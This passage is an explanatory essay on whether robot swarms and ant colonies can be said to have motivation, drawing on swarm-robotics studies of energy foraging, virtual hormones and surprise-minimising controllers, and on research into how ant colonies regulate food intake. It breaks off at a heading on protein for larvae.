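# Do Robot Swarms and Insect Colonies Have Motivation? Mechanism and Agency in Simple Collective Control Systems

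## Swarm control and the meanings of motivation

Swarm robotics is the engineering of groups of simple robots that work together without a central controller. Its models are ants, bees and other social insects, whose colonies forage, build and move to new nests although no insect directs the rest. Research picked up in the early 2000s, when engineers wanted to know whether robots could coordinate as ants do, through the traces they leave in their surroundings. In 2014 a Harvard team ran a swarm of 1,024 robots. People who build these systems often borrow words from animal psychology, describing robots as hungry, curious or lonely. Whether such words refer to anything in the robots or the swarm depends on how the machines work and on what "motivation" means, and researchers use that word for several quite different things.

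In a typical case, a small wheeled robot is working on a task it shares with the rest of its swarm when its battery runs low. A sensor reads the voltage, and the program converts the reading into a priority for recharging. When that priority is 0.7 and the task's is 0.6, the robot stops work and looks for a dock. Each free slot on the dock broadcasts a signal that carries 10 to 15 centimetres. The robot drives up to a slot, makes contact and charges. While it charges, its body blocks the signal, so no other robot tries for the same slot. Then it drives away. Kernbach (2011), in *Collective Energy Foraging of Robot Swarms and Robot Organisms*, describes robots of this type, the Jasmine microrobots, as "hungry", in quotation marks, when they need energy. Vijaya Kumar and Ghose (2017), in *Emotional Metaheuristics For in-situ Foraging Using Sensor Constrained Robot Swarms*, omit the quotation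 marks and base the rules of a simulated foraging swarm on what they call sensations of hunger and loneliness.

### Control without a controller

A swarm controller is a set of local rules that every member of a group follows, producing group behaviour without a central controller. For example, the robot at the dock reacts to its own voltage and to a signal a few inches away, and no dispatcher has to assign it a slot. *A Self-Guided Approach for Navigation in a Minimalistic Foraging Robotic Swarm* (Adams, Jarne Ornia and Mazo, 2021) describes even simpler robots, which measure neither their position in the arena nor their position relative to one another. Some act as beacons that guide the others, and in simulation the swarm's paths converged on routes close to the shortest one.

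Adams and colleagues took their design from the scent trails of ants. An ant that has found food lays scent on its way home, and other ants follow the scent and add to it. The scent evaporates, but ants on a short path complete more trips in an hour than ants on a long one, so the short path keeps the stronger scent and draws more ants, although no ant has compared the two. Biologists use the term stigmergy for coordination through marks in the environment, such as scent trails or half-built walls, that prompt the next action. The ethologist David McFarland defined it more broadly, as behaviour that follows directly from the effects of earlier behaviour on the local surroundings (quoted in Man Without Qualities' *Guilty Robots*, a 2009 blog post on one of his later books). His definition would also cover a robot that blocks a dock signal with its body and so sends the next robot elsewhere.

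Swarms also need some way to divide work, and many use response thresholds, the level of a stimulus at which a member starts a task. Suppose litter lands on a floor at 6 pieces a minute and a working robot removes 3. Four robots, A to D, can see the pile and have thresholds of 10, 20, 30 and 40 pieces. Each works as long as the pile is at least as large as its threshold. The pile reaches 10 after 100 seconds, and A starts. The pile then grows by only 3 pieces a minute until it reaches 20 at five minutes, when B joins and the growth stops. C and D stay idle. If A breaks down, the pile grows from 20 to 30 in a little over three minutes and C starts, which stops the growth again, though C has received no signal that A has failed. If the litter instead lands at 12 pieces a minute, all four robots end up working and the pile settles at 40.

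*Adaptive Control in Swarm Robotics* (2013) describes a foraging swarm that gets its energy from the food it collects. Its net energy is the energy in that food minus what the robots use to get it. When too many robots are active in a bounded area, they use energy searching the same ground, so there is a best number of foragers, and keeping the other robots idle saves energy. Giving the robots different thresholds is one simple way to avoid sending them all out at once.

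No litter robot holds an instruction to keep the pile at 20, and the level moves to 40 as soon as more litter arrives, which counts against saying that the group tries to keep it at 20. Berridge, in *Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (2004), lists setpoints and settling points among the major concepts in the study of motivation. A system with a setpoint compares a reading with a stored target and acts to close the gap. A settling point is the level at which opposing processes happen to balance, like the water level in a leaking bucket under a running tap. The pile has a settling point, while the Jasmine robot's rules for its own battery come much closer to a setpoint.

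### Where a motive might sit

Someone who watches the litter robots and remarks that they want a clean floor could have any of four things in mind.

The want might be in the member, as a variable inside robot A that rises and falls with the litter, or in the collective as a single system. Kernbach has something like this in mind when he describes swarm behaviour as a combination of collective "needs" and individual "desires". Some quantities do belong only to the group, such as net energy, which is a sum over all the robots that an engineer can compute from outside. But net energy would be a motive of the group only if something in the group registered it and changed the group's behaviour as a result.

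Engineers have done little to build such a thing. In *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*, Khan, Kasmarik and Barlow (2018) reviewed artificial systems with motivational mechanisms and found that swarm designers had mostly used them much as they would in a single agent. They distinguish distributed motivation from shared motivation. In distributed motivation, each member runs its own mechanism and acts on it, and group rules such as flocking shape the resulting behaviour. In shared motivation, the members interact while they construct the motivated behaviour, for instance by aligning their goals with a neighbour's. Khan and colleagues propose shared motivation for future work.

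The desire might instead belong to the designer. Pfeifer and Scheier, in *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of their textbook on robots and intelligence, point out that "task" is a designer's word. For example, somebody who wants short grass builds a robot to mow it. Animals on this view have no tasks. An observer who says that an ant's task is to collect food is summarizing the effect of the ant's behavior, and nothing inside the ant need represent that effect. Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, extend this point to furniture. A table can satisfy its owner's goal of supporting a computer, and one can ascribe that goal to the table, although the table may not possess it.

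Finally, the want might exist only in the observer's description. Pfeifer and Scheier give the example of a friend who gets up in a cafeteria and leaves. An observer could say that he is going to class, avoiding a chair, or moving his left leg forward. Each description is accurate, but it would be a mistake to infer a separate module in his head for each. Likewise, a rat or robot that follows a wall may contain nothing that corresponds to "follow the wall".

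They extend this relational thinking to autonomy, which they treat as a matter of degree. The more one agent knows about another's internal state, the better it can control the other, and the less autonomous the other is relative to it. A programmer who can read every voltage in the swarm would therefore find the swarm less autonomous than a visitor would. This is a reasonable account of control, but it makes autonomy a poor guide to whether the robot has an internal motive, because the robot's circuits are the same whoever is observing them.

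### Four senses of the word

In its widest sense, "motivation" means any internal state that determines behaviour. McFarland argued in 1991 that motivation in an automaton, artificial or animal, is the aspect of its total state that determines what it does. Luck and d'Inverno give the usual reason for positing such a state: if the response changes while the external situation stays constant, the difference must be internal. A Jasmine robot that passes a free slot when its battery is full and enters the same slot an hour later therefore has a motivation in this sense. So does a vending machine that gives a drink at the press of a button only if someone has put in a coin. One proposal in psychology excludes such cases by making hormones and neuromodulators part of the definition, but this also excludes every robot by stipulation.

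A drive is something more specific: an internal state that registers a deficit, such as low energy, and raises the priority of behaviour that corrects it. The psychologist Clark Hull gave the idea its most influential form. A physiological need produces a drive, the drive energises behaviour, and the animal learns to repeat whatever reduces the need. Hull treated drive as unspecific energy and let habit supply the direction, so that in the simplest version of his theory the tendency to make a response is a product:

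tendency to respond = drive × habit strength

A starving rat with no relevant habit has a strong drive but no particular direction, and a well-trained rat that has just eaten has the habit but not the drive.

The mechanism behind a drive can be simple, as feeding in the blowfly shows. A nerve connects the fly's gut to its brain, and stretch receptors in one of the nerve's branches fire as food passes into the foregut. *Regulation of Tarsal Taste Threshold* cites experiments in which flies ate more than twice the normal amount after researchers cut this nerve. The evidence is mixed on whether the state of the gut also shifts the fly's taste threshold, the concentration of sugar at which it responds. *Regulation of Labellar and Tarsal Taste Thresholds* lists studies in which the threshold on the mouthparts rose after free feeding, and one in which it fell during starvation, alongside others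 that found no such change. Where the effect occurs, the drive works by changing a response threshold, which a robot's program can also do with a line of arithmetic.

A deficit alone is not enough for a drive. Pfeifer and Scheier describe a robot that collects soda cans and has to leave them to recharge. If it stays at the charger too long, so many cans pile up that it can never clear them all, which they call an irrecoverable deficit. The robot can have this deficit even if nothing in it detects the pile. For its battery, by contrast, it has a sensor and a rule that acts on the reading.

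Frederick Toates, a later theorist, thought Hull's account left out too much of the outside world. He defined motivation as the product of an internal state and an incentive, so thirst and the availability of water have to act together. If this definition is taken literally, motivation is zero when either factor is zero, which makes it hard to explain why a thirsty animal with no sign of water would start to search. The Jasmine robot illustrates both theories. It starts searching because its battery reading is low, usually when it is well outside the 10 to 15 centimetre range of a dock's signal, and this looks like Hull's drive. Its final approach requires both a low battery and a free slot, as in Toates's product.

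The battery and blowfly examples do little to explain curiosity. Khan and colleagues cite an experiment in which monkeys worked at a complex puzzle without a reward. Human infants also do many things that don't reduce hunger or thirst. Psychologists proposed drives to explore and to manipulate, but critics replied that drives were supposed to restore a balance in the body, which exploration does not do. Engineers have since built curiosity into machines by rewarding novelty, prediction error or progress in prediction.

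Because their field includes all of these designs, Khan and colleagues define motivation by its position in the control loop, between sensing and action selection. It is a mechanism that uses the agent's present sensations and its memories of past ones to generate goals, which then influence what the agent does. The definition is useful to a builder, but it leaves open whether the goals are explicit structures or only implicit feedback about utility. If implicit goals count, the Jasmine robot's rise in recharging priority is a motivation. But if the robot must produce a goal as a separate item that its action selection can then use, it is doubtful that comparing 0.7 with 0.6 is enough.

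The most cognitively demanding sense of motivation comes from the other half of McFarland's 1991 distinction, the autonomous agent. He argued that such an agent has a degree of self-control and that its motivational state includes a cognitive evaluation of the likely consequences of possible future behaviour. Luck and d'Inverno's formal specification shows what a mechanism of roughly this kind could look like. The agent has a repository of known goals. For any set of these goals, a function takes the agent's motivations and existing goals and returns a number representing the effect that satisfying the set would have on the motivations. The agent adopts the set with the highest number.

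McFarland's later vocabulary, as Man Without Qualities reports it, makes finer distinctions. A goal-achieving system changes its behaviour, perhaps by stopping, once it reaches a certain goal. A goal-seeking system works towards a goal without representing it, and in a goal-directed system a representation of the goal informs the behaviour. The Jasmine robot is goal-achieving when it stops charging at full voltage, and its search for a dock is at least goal-seeking. Showing that the search is goal-directed would require finding out, among other things, whether it depends on what a charge is currently worth to the robot, which behavioural experiments can probe.

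McFarland also held that evaluation implies optimisation with respect to some criterion, but a system can be optimised without doing any evaluation itself. A Jasmine robot should ideally start looking for a dock at 3.65 volts, because below 3.2 volts it has only three to five minutes before it goes dead. The engineer weighed those consequences and put the resulting number in the robot's program, much as an ant might get a well-placed threshold from natural selection.

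That leaves the felt want, which is probably what most people mean when they say that an animal is hungry. Research on animal welfare uses motivation in a sense close to this one. Franks (2019), in *What do animals want?*, describes how researchers use tests of motivation to rank the resources that matter to captive animals, and how some of them cite changes in motivation after a painful experience as evidence that a species is sentient. She also shows that the results can be unstable. Rats in one series of studies worked hard for opioids, but in a later series rats avoided them when they lived in structurally and socially complex housing. So what an animal wants depends on its state. A robot's behaviour at a dock also depends on its state, so an argument for feeling has to rest on more than that dependence.

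### What each sense implies for a swarm

Whether a swarm of Jasmine robots has any motivation of its own depends on what motivation means. If motivation is whatever part of a total state determines behaviour, the swarm has it, because the positions and voltages of its members together determine what the group does next. This definition is so broad that a sand dune in the wind also has motivation. If motivation has to be felt, we would need a theory of which systems feel anything, as well as a diagram of priorities and thresholds, to answer the question.

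If motivation requires evaluating the likely results of actions, whether a swarm has it depends on the controller. A robot that compares two stored priorities does not predict results, and it is not obvious that fifty such robots together do. But Kernbach also mentions swarms that agree on a joint course of action by bargaining or auction before any robot moves. For these swarms, we would need to know whether the bids reflect the likely results of each course. Writers also disagree about what follows from having motivation. Luck and d'Inverno call any agent with its own motivations autonomous, including a riveting robot with "hunger" and "achievement". For McFarland, an automaton can have motivation and still be an automaton.

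Drive is the sense of motivation that leaves the most to find out about a swarm. Each Jasmine robot has a state that registers its own low charge and changes its priorities, so each has a drive in the engineering sense. When all fifty batteries are low, all fifty robots are in this state, but the swarm as a whole has a drive only if something in it also tracks the shared shortage and changes how the robots respond.

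## Robot swarms described as hungry or curious

In the Jasmine swarm, hunger starts with a reading of one robot's battery. In *Specialization and generalization of robot behaviour in swarm energy foraging* (2011), Serge Kernbach, Olga Kernbach and colleagues studied how well groups of these robots kept themselves charged while they worked. The robots' work was to drive around an arena, collect readings from their infrared sensors and send the data to a server.

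### Hunger in the Jasmine swarm

A Jasmine robot is three centimetres square and runs for about an hour and a quarter on a charge. Its program sorts the battery reading into five energy states, including critical, hungry, satisfied and full. The robot also has one of four roles: working, searching for the docking station, waiting near it, or recharging. In the critical state, it drops its task and searches for the dock. In the hungry state, it leaves for the dock only if hunger has a higher priority than the task.

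The robot can also have what Kernbach and colleagues call a "collective instinct", which makes it recharge only until it is satisfied rather than until its battery is full. This benefits the group by freeing the slot sooner for another robot, but the rule is just a lower cut-off on the robot's own charge. A robot alone in the arena would leave the dock at the same point. The engineers, not the robot, took the queue into account when they chose the cut-off.

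To compare strategies, the team measured efficiency, the share of its time that a robot spends working:

efficiency = time working ÷ (time working + searching + waiting + recharging)

A Jasmine robot takes about as long to recharge as to run down, so a swarm that keeps itself charged can work at most 50% of the time, even if every robot always finds a free charging slot instantly. A robot that never recharges works 100% of the time until its battery dies, so a high percentage can also be a bad sign. Greedy strategies, in which each robot looks after its own battery, reached 14.5% to 21%. A strategy modelled on animal foraging reached 33% to 38%.

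Some of the greedy strategies' loss comes from how search time grows with the size of the arena. A robot that senses out to a distance R on each side and drives at speed v sweeps an area of 2Rv every second, so it needs about S/(2Rv) seconds to search an area S. If the arena grows in proportion to the number of robots N, so does the search time, and N robots that each search for that long use energy proportional to N². Useful work grows only in proportion to N, so doubling the swarm doubles the work but quadruples the energy spent on searching. Packing more robots into the same arena shortens the search. By the team's estimate, 2 robots cover it in about a minute and 13 in about ten seconds. But with 50 or 60 robots in 1.6 square metres, almost none could move.

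Timing explains much of the rest. Robots that start with equal charge and share one threshold become hungry at almost the same time. Some fill the charging slots while the others crowd around the station, and later they all get hungry together again. The animal-inspired strategy breaks up this cycle by mixing two kinds of robot.

"Spontaneous" robots set their priorities only by their own energy. On a scale where 185 is the maximum and 120 is dead, they count as hungry at 180 and leave the dock after gaining 5 points. But if one meets waiting robots while searching, it goes back to work, on the assumption that they need the slot more. "Inertial" robots count as hungry only at 170. The priority of searching then climbs step by step until it overtakes the priority of work. Part of each priority carries over from one moment to the next, so these robots tend to continue what they are doing. They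 also count their teammates' messages. Those from waiting robots raise the priority of work and those from working robots lower it, so an inertial robot tends to go to the dock when few others are queueing.

In ten-minute runs with three docking slots, six spontaneous robots worked 47.8% of the time, but their average energy fell below the critical mark of 150. Six inertial robots stayed above the mark but worked only 24.7% of the time. A group with three of each worked 37.8% of the time, with an average energy of about 155. In harder conditions, work time fell below the range of 33% to 38%. Ten mixed robots worked around 30% of the time, and thirty in a larger arena with five slots worked 23% of the time, compared with 13% under the greedy strategy. Half of the thirty robots were dead by the end under either strategy.

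A real battery drains too slowly for a ten-minute run, so the team gave each robot a simulated energy value that fell from maximum to "dead" in about 4.4 minutes. A robot could therefore be "dead" with most of its real charge left.

Kernbach and colleagues describe such deaths as a form of self-regulation. When ten greedy robots shared three slots, three or four of them died, and the survivors then did about as well as a group that had started with six. None of the robots has a rule about group size, although an observer could easily conclude that the swarm was reducing itself to the size its energy supply could support. Robots die until there are enough slots for the rest, so the number of survivors is a settling point, like the level of the litter pile.

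The team also writes that some robots "preferred" to remain in one role. In a sample run with five inertial and five spontaneous robots, one spontaneous robot switched roles very often, while another with the same program recharged just once. One inertial robot switched as often as a spontaneous one would. Kernbach and colleagues think these differences come from where the robots are in the arena and how they obstruct each other, though they admit the cause is hard to establish. If they are right, the preference comes from the robot's situation rather than the robot itself. Swapping two robots' positions early in a run should then swap their specialities, whereas a robot with a preference of its own would keep its speciality after the swap.

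The swarm's total energy is a candidate for a group motive, but none of the robots receives this figure or acts on it. The researchers calculated it from the individual readings in the robots' log files and used it to produce the averages above. As a single variable, it exists only in their analysis.

The closest substitute inside the swarm is the inertial robots' count of messages from waiting teammates. When energy is short, more robots wait at the dock, so the number waiting carries some information about the shared shortage. The count also affects what a robot does, but in an odd direction for a drive. An inertial robot that receives messages from many waiting teammates puts off recharging and keeps working. In a shortage it therefore goes on using energy at the higher rate, since a moving Jasmine robot draws about 200 milliamps, against 20 or less when it stands still and communicates.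 The rule makes sense when slots are the bottleneck, because joining a queue brings no more energy into the swarm. However, it is a rule for sharing a dock, and calling it the hunger of the group would be a stretch. The swarm also has no single count, since each robot counts the messages it happens to receive from its changing neighbours.

### Shared stores and virtual hormones

Other engineers have built robots that respond to a quantity shared by the group. Krieger, Billeter and Keller (2000), in *Ant-like task allocation and recruitment in cooperative robots*, tested groups of foraging robots that followed rules borrowed from ants. *The call of duty*, a companion paper by Krieger and Billeter, describes how the robots divided the work. Teams of up to twelve real robots had to maintain a store of energy in their nest by collecting food items. Each robot went out to forage when the nest's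 energy fell below its own threshold, so more robots foraged when the store was lower.

Groups foraged more efficiently than single robots and kept the group's energy higher. The advantage shrank in larger groups, most probably because the robots interfered with one another while foraging. When food was clustered, groups whose members could recruit others, as ants do, were more efficient than groups that shared no information.

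This is much closer to a group drive than anything in the Jasmine swarm. A low store is a deficit of the whole group, the robots respond to it, and their response corrects it. Whether the swarm itself detects the deficit depends on how the robots get information about the energy level. If a computer at the nest measures the level and broadcasts it, every robot receives the same hunger signal, but that signal comes from a central device. If each robot estimates the level from what it encounters in the nest, the information comes from the swarm's own interactions. The threshold rule could be identical in both cases, so watching the robots forage would not reveal which arrangement they use.

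A swarm can also adjust its foraging without any robot measuring the state of the group. In *Self-Organised Task Allocation in a Group of Robots*, Labella, Dorigo and Deneubourg aim to tune the number of foragers using robots that rely only on local information and do not communicate. Kernbach and colleagues summarise this line of work as follows. A robot that finds more prey than the others becomes more inclined to forage, while an unsuccessful one becomes less inclined and eventually stays in the nest, where it is out of the way. They call this inclination "foraging motivation", but it amounts to a running record of that robot's success and failure in finding prey.

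Virtual hormones offer another way to connect a robot's behaviour to the state of the group. A virtual hormone is a number that rises with a stimulus and decays over time, so its current value reflects how often the stimulus has occurred recently. Wilson, Timmis and Tyrrell (2019), in *An Amalgamation of Hormone Inspired Arbitration Systems for Application in Robot Swarms*, used several at once in a simulated foraging swarm. One of them depends on "demand", which compares the rate at which the swarm needs to collect items with the rate it has achieved so far:

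demand = target number of items ÷ time allowed − (items stored + 1) ÷ time elapsed

Suppose the target is 100 items in 500 seconds. If the nest holds 39 items after 250 seconds, demand is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04 items per second, and the swarm is behind. If it holds 59, demand is −0.04, and the swarm is ahead.

Each robot then updates its speed hormone:

new level = decay factor × old level + a × demand − b × return hormone

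Here a and b are fixed weights, and the return hormone rises whenever the robot has to avoid a wall or another robot. A robot in a crowded spot therefore slows down, and if its return hormone passes 50, it goes back to the nest. The normal speed is 35 centimetres per second, the speed at which the simulated swarm collected the most food per unit of energy. High demand can raise the speed to 50 centimetres per second, which uses more energy.

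Demand fits the engineering definition of a drive fairly well. It measures a deficit against a stored target, depends on the total the robots have brought in, and changes what each robot does next. But the user chooses the target and the deadline. To keep the design decentralised, Wilson and colleagues let robots read the demand only in the nest. Outside, each robot acts on the last value it read, so two robots that left at different times may be responding to different shortages.

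*Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis, 2018) describes CogSis, a controller that simulates a swarm inside a single robot. It is designed to keep the robot both charged and cool, even when the charger is in a hot area. The simulated agents move between two attractors, one for charging and one for avoiding heat, and the robot's battery and temperature sensors set the strength of each attractor. When more than half the agents are close to one attractor, the robot recalls the lamp colour it associates with charging or with heat. It then moves toward the colour for charging or away from the colour for heat.

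Stovold and colleagues define a motive as the likelihood that an agent will pick an action when a suitable context arises. In the virtual flock this takes the form of momentum, the flock's tendency to keep going. Each agent projects a goal some distance ahead, in the average direction its neighbours are heading, and moves towards it. The part of CogSis that most resembles hunger is the battery reading, which comes in through the attractors. The design classes these as context rather than motive.

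### Curiosity and its opposite

Curiosity has no obvious measure comparable to a battery level. Among the designs that Khan and colleagues reviewed, a simulated flock by Saunders and Gero comes fairly close to curiosity in the everyday sense. As its agents moved through environments such as art galleries, they calculated how interesting each situation was and moved towards higher scores. Moderately novel situations scored highest.

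In *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, Kaiser and Hamann (2024) reward robots for avoiding surprise, meaning the difference between a robot's sensor readings and its predictions of them. This is almost the opposite of systems built to be curious, which often seek out surprise. Kaiser and Hamann took loose inspiration from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that organisms constantly reduce their prediction errors.

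Every robot in the swarm has two small neural networks. The actor takes the current sensor readings and the robot's last action and outputs the next action. The predictor takes the same readings and the action that the robot is about to perform, and outputs a forecast of the next readings. An evolutionary algorithm sets the strengths of the connections in both networks. It starts with random values, tests each pair of networks in a whole swarm of identical robots, and makes slightly altered copies of pairs, favouring those with high scores. The score, or fitness, is the average accuracy of the predictions:

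F = (1 ÷ TNR) × Σ (1 − |p − s|)

T is the number of time steps, N the number of robots and R the number of sensors on each robot. The sum runs over every sensor on every robot at every time step, where p is the sensor's predicted value and s is its actual value. Perfect prediction gives a score of 1. A robot with 14 on-off sensors that always mispredicts exactly one scores 13/14, or about 0.93. The formula does not specify what the swarm should do.

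In the main simulations, 100 agents moved on a square grid whose edges wrapped around. At each step, an agent could turn 90 degrees or move one cell forward if that cell was empty. Its 14 sensors detected which nearby cells were occupied. Kaiser and Hamann varied the grid from 11 to 30 cells a side, so that agents filled between 83% and 11% of it, and ran evolution 50 times on each grid size, for 100 generations per run. The median best fitness ranged from 0.71 to 0.93 and was lowest at intermediate densities.

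They sorted the results into nine patterns: lines, pairs, squares, triangular lattices, swirls, random dispersion, and three kinds of grouping. Crowded grids produced mostly groups, while sparse ones produced more pairs, lines and dispersed agents. All nine patterns make the surroundings easy to predict. In a line, for example, each agent repeatedly outputs a forward move that the agent in front blocks, so its sensor readings stay the same. In a lattice, the agents turn on the spot and their sensor readings are much the same in every direction.

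Critics of theories like Friston's have long raised the "dark-room problem", which is that a creature that only wanted to avoid surprise could find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. Friston's defenders reply that a dark room would surprise a creature whose model of the world did not predict one. Kaiser and Hamann add that a swarm robot's environment is made up of other moving robots, which can provoke more active behaviour. Their results support this only in part. The agents have to move to form a pattern, but once it has formed they mostly stand still or turn in place, so their surroundings become more or less as unchanging as the dark room.

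Comparing the evolved networks with random ones helps to separate the effect of evolution from that of the grid. For each grid size, Kaiser and Hamann generated 50 random pairs of networks. They also generated 50 batches of 5,000 random pairs and kept the best predictor from each batch, which took as many evaluations as evolution did. The evolved pairs predicted better than both random sets on every grid. On grids of 19 or more cells a side, they also brought a larger share of the agents into the dominant pattern than the best random pairs did. But the mix of patterns differed significantly between the evolved pairs and the best random pairs on only two of the twenty grid sizes. Choosing good predictors from a large random batch thus produces a broadly similar range of behaviour, although gradual evolution was the most likely to produce lines, pairs and squares, which require exact positioning.

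The patterns can also look like goals that the swarm pursues. When the researchers removed 12 agents from a formation in which 82% of the swarm stood in lines, the share dropped to 69%, then rose to almost 80% after another 500 steps. The agents were running the same networks as before, and an agent that had lost the neighbour in front of it was free to move again until something blocked it, so the recovery doesn't show that the swarm wanted its lines back.

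### Where the surprise is computed

During those 500 steps of repair, the swarm's level of surprise did not affect the agents' actions, because the actor chooses each action without using the predictor's output. Kaiser and Hamann note that the predictor is "not required for the mere execution" of an evolved behaviour. In this offline version, where evolution finishes before the swarm goes to work, the robots would move in exactly the same way without the predictor. The evolutionary algorithm had used surprise earlier to select controllers, much as natural selection uses survival.

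In another experiment, Kaiser and Hamann set out to make the agents form lines, so they fixed all 14 predictions in advance to the readings that an agent in a line would have. With its outputs fixed, the predictor had no function, and they removed it. They kept the same fitness formula, and lines formed in every run on both grids they tried. The selection process that had supplied the "innate motivation" now specified a task in the ordinary way, and the agents no longer made predictions.

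The online version is less clear-cut, because evolution continues while the robots operate. Kaiser and Hamann used small two-wheeled Thymio II robots, each with an added computer and a bumper for pushing wooden cubes. Four of them drove around an arena while a fifth, the master, stayed outside. The master sent all four the same pair of networks, which they ran for ten seconds. Each robot then calculated its own prediction score and sent it back. The master combined the scores and kept the new pair if it beat the current best. Then it usually sent out a mutated copy of the best pair, but one time in five it retested the best pair instead.

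Here the running robots do compute surprise, and the master holds a single score for the whole group, which the Jasmine swarm lacks. The score affects behaviour only by determining which controller the robots run next, so it doesn't influence their actions within the ten seconds. A hungry Jasmine robot changes course because its charge is low, whereas a Thymio with high surprise carries on until the master replaces its networks. Mutation also continues at the same rate whether surprise is high or low, so high surprise does not intensify the search for something better. This looks more like trial-and-error learning than a drive. It also relies on a central robot, so it isn't strictly a swarm controller, which would use local rules alone.

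The real robots completed four valid runs of about 65 minutes, and a fifth ended early because of connection errors. The median best fitness reached 0.91. In three runs the robots ended up driving in circles, and in the fourth they drove backwards. They had cleared some space among the cubes early on, and circling in an empty space keeps the sensor readings steady. Four runs are enough to show that the method works on physical machines, but too few to show much about how varied the behaviour would be.

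Kaiser, Hamann and several colleagues titled an earlier paper on these experiments "An innate motivation to tidy your room". In some simulated runs, the robots did push cubes into small clusters. The probable cause was a safety rule that protected the motors by making a robot turn away once it was pushing more than about ten cubes, which left the cubes in a pile. Neither the fitness formula nor the safety rule has anything to do with tidiness, so the robots had no motivation to tidy in this case, despite the title.

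Kaiser and Hamann suggest using the predictor's output to choose actions, which would make surprise part of the swarm's moment-to-moment control. *Division of labour in robot swarms with minimize surprise*, from CASCB, a research centre at the University of Konstanz, describes a project that aims to extend the method to robots that divide up their work. If the predictor helped choose actions, removing it would change what the robots did next, and their behaviour would depend partly on what they expected to sense.

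## Hunger and choice in insect colonies

The foraging robots that Krieger and Billeter modelled on ants kept a shared store of energy in their nest. Ants that live on liquid food have no central store. A worker carries the food in her crop, a pouch that stretches as it fills, and passes it mouth to mouth to her nestmates. In a review of ant nutrition, Csata and Dussutour (2019) report that about 10% to 20% of workers collect food. These foragers supply the whole colony, although each meets only some of her nestmates on any one visit to the nest.

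### How a colony fills up

Greenwald, Baltiansky and Feinerman (2018), in *Individual crop loads provide local control for collective food intake in ant colonies*, measured the food in each ant's crop as hungry colonies filled up. They starved three colonies of *Camponotus sanctus*, a large ant with a translucent abdomen, for three to five weeks, then fed them sugar water containing a fluorescent dye. Each colony had 53 to 100 ants. A camera under the glass floor recorded the glow from each crop, and a second camera above read a barcode on each ant's back. The three colonies had twelve regular foragers in total, which fed at the source 139 times and took part in 1,227 mouth-to-mouth exchanges. The sugar water never ran out, so any slowdown in feeding had to come from the ants.

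The team divided the food in the colony at each moment by the amount at which intake finally levelled off. The result, F, runs from 0 in a starved colony to 1 in a satisfied one. Each forager delivered food at a rate roughly proportional to the room left:

food delivered per minute by one forager ≈ m × (1 − F)

Here m is a constant. The colony's total intake is this rate multiplied by the number of active foragers, so it rose at first, as more foragers joined, and then fell. The relationship held for foragers whether they started early or late, which rules out each ant slowing down after a certain number of trips as the explanation.

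A forager has no access to F, but she experiences its effects in her exchanges. A recipient took, on average, about 14% of the room left in her crop, and the amount the forager was carrying made little difference. Suppose a forager meets four nestmates whose crops are 0%, 20%, 60% and 80% full. The room left averages 60% of a crop, so an average exchange transfers about 8% of a crop, and the forager can pass on half a crop in six exchanges. Once her nestmates are 90% full on average, an exchange transfers 1.4% of a crop, and she needs about 36 exchanges to pass on the same amount.

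In the real colonies, the ants that a forager met were a fairly representative sample of the colony, so the average exchange shrank in proportion to 1 − F. The size of the exchanges accounted for 96% of the variation in average unloading rates. Exchanges also became less frequent as the colonies filled, but frequency accounted for only 52% of the variation, and size and frequency together accounted for 99%. Earlier explanations had assumed that recipients were either empty or full, and that foragers in a well-fed colony spent longer looking for an empty one. The model ignores the exchanges in which a forager received food instead of giving it, which made up about 12% of the flow.

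Slower unloading kept foragers in the nest longer, while the time they spent outside barely changed. According to the team's fitted line, a forager made trips about five and a half times as often when the colony was empty as when it was full. Foragers usually left with some food still in their crops, so an empty crop was not usually what prompted them to leave. The amount of food remaining varied widely from trip to trip, but its average stayed nearly constant as the colony filled.

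To work out what makes a forager leave, Greenwald and colleagues had to guess when she decides. If she decides at regular intervals or after each exchange, her decision depends on both her own crop and the state of the colony. If she decides each time she has unloaded another 10% of her capacity, her decision depends on her crop, and the colony's state has almost no effect. The recipients still control how often she decides, because they control how fast her crop empties, but she needs no other information about the colony.

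The data show that this rule would be enough, but not that the ants use it. The version in which a forager decides after each exchange explained 92% of the variation in exits, compared with 71% for the version based on unloading. This comparison is rough because the team fitted each version to a different set of supposed decisions. The foragers also went deeper into the nest as the colony filled. *Emergent regulation of ant foraging frequency* discusses the possibility that a nest's layout and the way an ant moves through it together reduce the computation she has to do.

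### Who is hungry

The best test of whether the colony's state causes the change in foraging used a wall. The team divided the nests of two more colonies so that only 33 of 69 ants in one and 31 of 95 in the other were on the side with access to food. The others, including the queen and the brood, stayed hungry behind the wall. As the fed side filled up, the foragers spent longer in the nest and intake levelled off. When the researchers removed the wall, the foragers spent much less time in the nest on each visit, and the food in the colony rose to a second plateau. The food source was the same, so the foragers' response to it had changed with the state of the colony.

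This fits the engineering definition of a drive quite well. The empty space in the colony's crops is a deficit of the whole group. It makes a forager's crop empty faster, so she leaves sooner, and her trips reduce the deficit. In the Jasmine swarm, the nearest equivalent was a count of waiting teammates, which made a robot put off recharging. The ants' signal works in the direction a drive requires, and it comes from the members' interactions rather than a central device.

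While the wall was in place, more than half of each colony was starving, yet foraging slowed because the foragers met only well-fed ants. The colony's hunger signal is therefore accurate only when foragers meet a representative sample of the colony. Drives in single animals can fail in a similar way, as in the blowflies that overate with a severed gut nerve, and nobody concludes from this that an intact blowfly has no hunger.

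It is less clear whether the colony has a target. Greenwald and colleagues calculated F themselves by adding up the deliveries, and they defined F = 1 afterwards as the level at which intake stopped. That level doesn't simply reflect how much the ants can hold. In *Feeding and Stocking Up* (2009), Buffin, Denis and colleagues followed radioactively labelled sugar through nests of another ant, *Formica fusca*. About 70% of the final harvest arrived within the first hour, and the total was little more than a quarter of the colony's estimated storage capacity.

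It is plausible that each ant has a target for the amount of food in her own crop and that the colony's total is the sum of these targets. Hungry newcomers would then raise the total, as they did when the wall came out. In Berridge's terms, the colony would have a settling point that results from many individual setpoints. The ants' total depends on how many members there are to feed, unlike the level of the litter robots' pile. That makes it a better candidate for a need of the group, even though nothing in the nest records the total.

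### Protein for the larvae

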